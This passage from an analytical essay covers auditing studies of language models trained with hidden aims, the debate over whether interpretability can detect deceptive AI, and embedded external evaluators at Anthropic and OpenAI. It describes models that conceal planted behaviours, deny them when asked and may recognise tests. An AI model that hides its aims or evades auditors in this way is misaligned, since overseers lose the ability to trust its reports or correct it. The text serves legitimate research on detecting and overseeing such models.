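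All three teams with fuller access discovered the aim, and the fourth did not. The successful teams' techniques included searching the training data, prompting the model to behave in revealing ways, and using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into a large number of patterns, many of which people can label. An investigator can check which patterns are active when the model does something odd, and may find one that responds to text about the biases of reward models.

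It is hard to tell how much interpretability contributed to this result, which is often cited as a success for the field. The three teams had two advantages over the fourth, and one was access to the training data, which included documents that described the biases in plain English. Shen's levels don't cover training data, because a person can read it without being able to run the model or understand its parameters. With only four teams, luck and skill could also have made a difference.

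In a follow-up study, the researchers, who by then knew the model's aim, compared eight techniques. In a purely behavioural one, they had the model write the user's side of a conversation instead of its own, which produced information about the biases that the model would not give in its usual role. So the fourth team's failure shows that people can run a model for three days and miss its aim, but it doesn't show that behavioural tests could not have found it.

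A larger successor gives more support to behavioural methods. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 language models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring a particular country, and would not admit to it when asked. They gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and compared how often it identified the behaviour. Tools that examined the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent the models prompts, especially those that used another model to generate a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator, which echoes the finding that good explanations don't necessarily improve people's decisions.

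In both experiments, researchers planted the behaviour. An aim that arises by accident in ordinary training might leave fainter traces, and the training data would contain no document describing it.

### Amodei and Nanda

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is the best-known recent case for understanding models from the inside. Amodei argued that AI was advancing so quickly that powerful systems might arrive before anyone understood them, and that it was unacceptable for humanity to know so little about how they work. He compared the goal to an MRI scan, in which developers would examine a model for problems such as a tendency to deceive, treat them through further training, and scan it again. He hoped that by 2027 interpretability could reliably detect most problems.

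Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied to this kind of hope a few weeks later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda agreed that behaviour is an unreliable guide to a system that may be deceptive, but argued that interpretability is not reliable either. Current tools leave part of a network's activity unexplained, and their findings may be wrong. Showing that a network contains no deception is also much harder than finding an example of it. Nanda recommended using both kinds of evidence as layers of an imperfect defence.

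Combining behavioural tests with an inspection of a model's internals can catch more deceptive models than either check alone, and it helps most when the two checks fail for different reasons. Suppose 20% of deceptive models pass the behavioural tests and 30% pass the inspection. If the two checks fail independently, only 6% pass both. But if every deceptive model that passes the tests also passes the inspection, 20% still get through, and the inspection adds nothing to the tests.

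In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei still gave interpretability a central role, because understanding a model could let people work out what it would do in situations they can't test. By September 2026, he was also calling for outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) traces the company's promise to bring in evaluators back to his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Nanda's team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) proposes choosing specific safety problems, trying the simplest method first and measuring whether it helps.

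The two disagree mainly about how reliable looking inside a model can become, and less about its value. Results so far support Nanda's view, since explanation methods have missed planted shortcuts and behavioural tools have done better at finding planted behaviours. That could change as explanation methods improve. If it doesn't, anyone who insists on reliable knowledge of a model's internals before trusting it would have to withhold trust from every system that might deceive its testers, however well it behaved.

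### Trusting outside assessors

Most people will never test an advanced AI system thoroughly or look inside one. They know only what developers publish about the strongest models, and developers have a stake in whether those models are judged trustworthy. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, began to let outsiders work inside their companies.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model from outside is not enough. The model may recognise the test. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. These problems do not fit neatly under either behaviour or internals. A record of what a model did during training is evidence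 of its behaviour, but only the developer has it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. Anthropic said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported for a Ukrainian news site that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, including customers' data, legal advice and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

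OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with its own task:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, with a team of six for four months.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Reinforcement learning is training by reward.
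- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review the company's internal tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the models' internals.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its work is the part of the programme least directed at the public, even though it comes closest to what supporters of interpretability want.

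Transluce describes the terms of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December 2026, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. They can ask for more access and will report any requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI approves the staff and covers computing costs. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce cannot publish results about unreleased models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings. The public therefore won't learn what the assessment found about an unreleased model, and the lack of published results isn't evidence that it found no problems.

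Assessors' access to employees is also disputed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. No assessor has access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

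Restrictions like these matter because a favourable verdict is good evidence only if the assessor could have reached and published an unfavourable one. METR at least lets readers see the changes it makes to its reviews. After reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, explained how they differed, and said it expected Anthropic to update the public report. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access to their models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no agreed standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it.

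The first results show how much the public may have to take on trust. METR's pilot assessment of four companies early in the year, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. By November this had changed with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

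Readers who accept those conclusions are like von Eschenbach's patient, who trusts a doctor, who trusts a technician, who presumably understands the machine. Here the people at the end of the chain were researchers at METR and Anthropic. They had seen the evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both groups remained significantly uncertain about what it meant.
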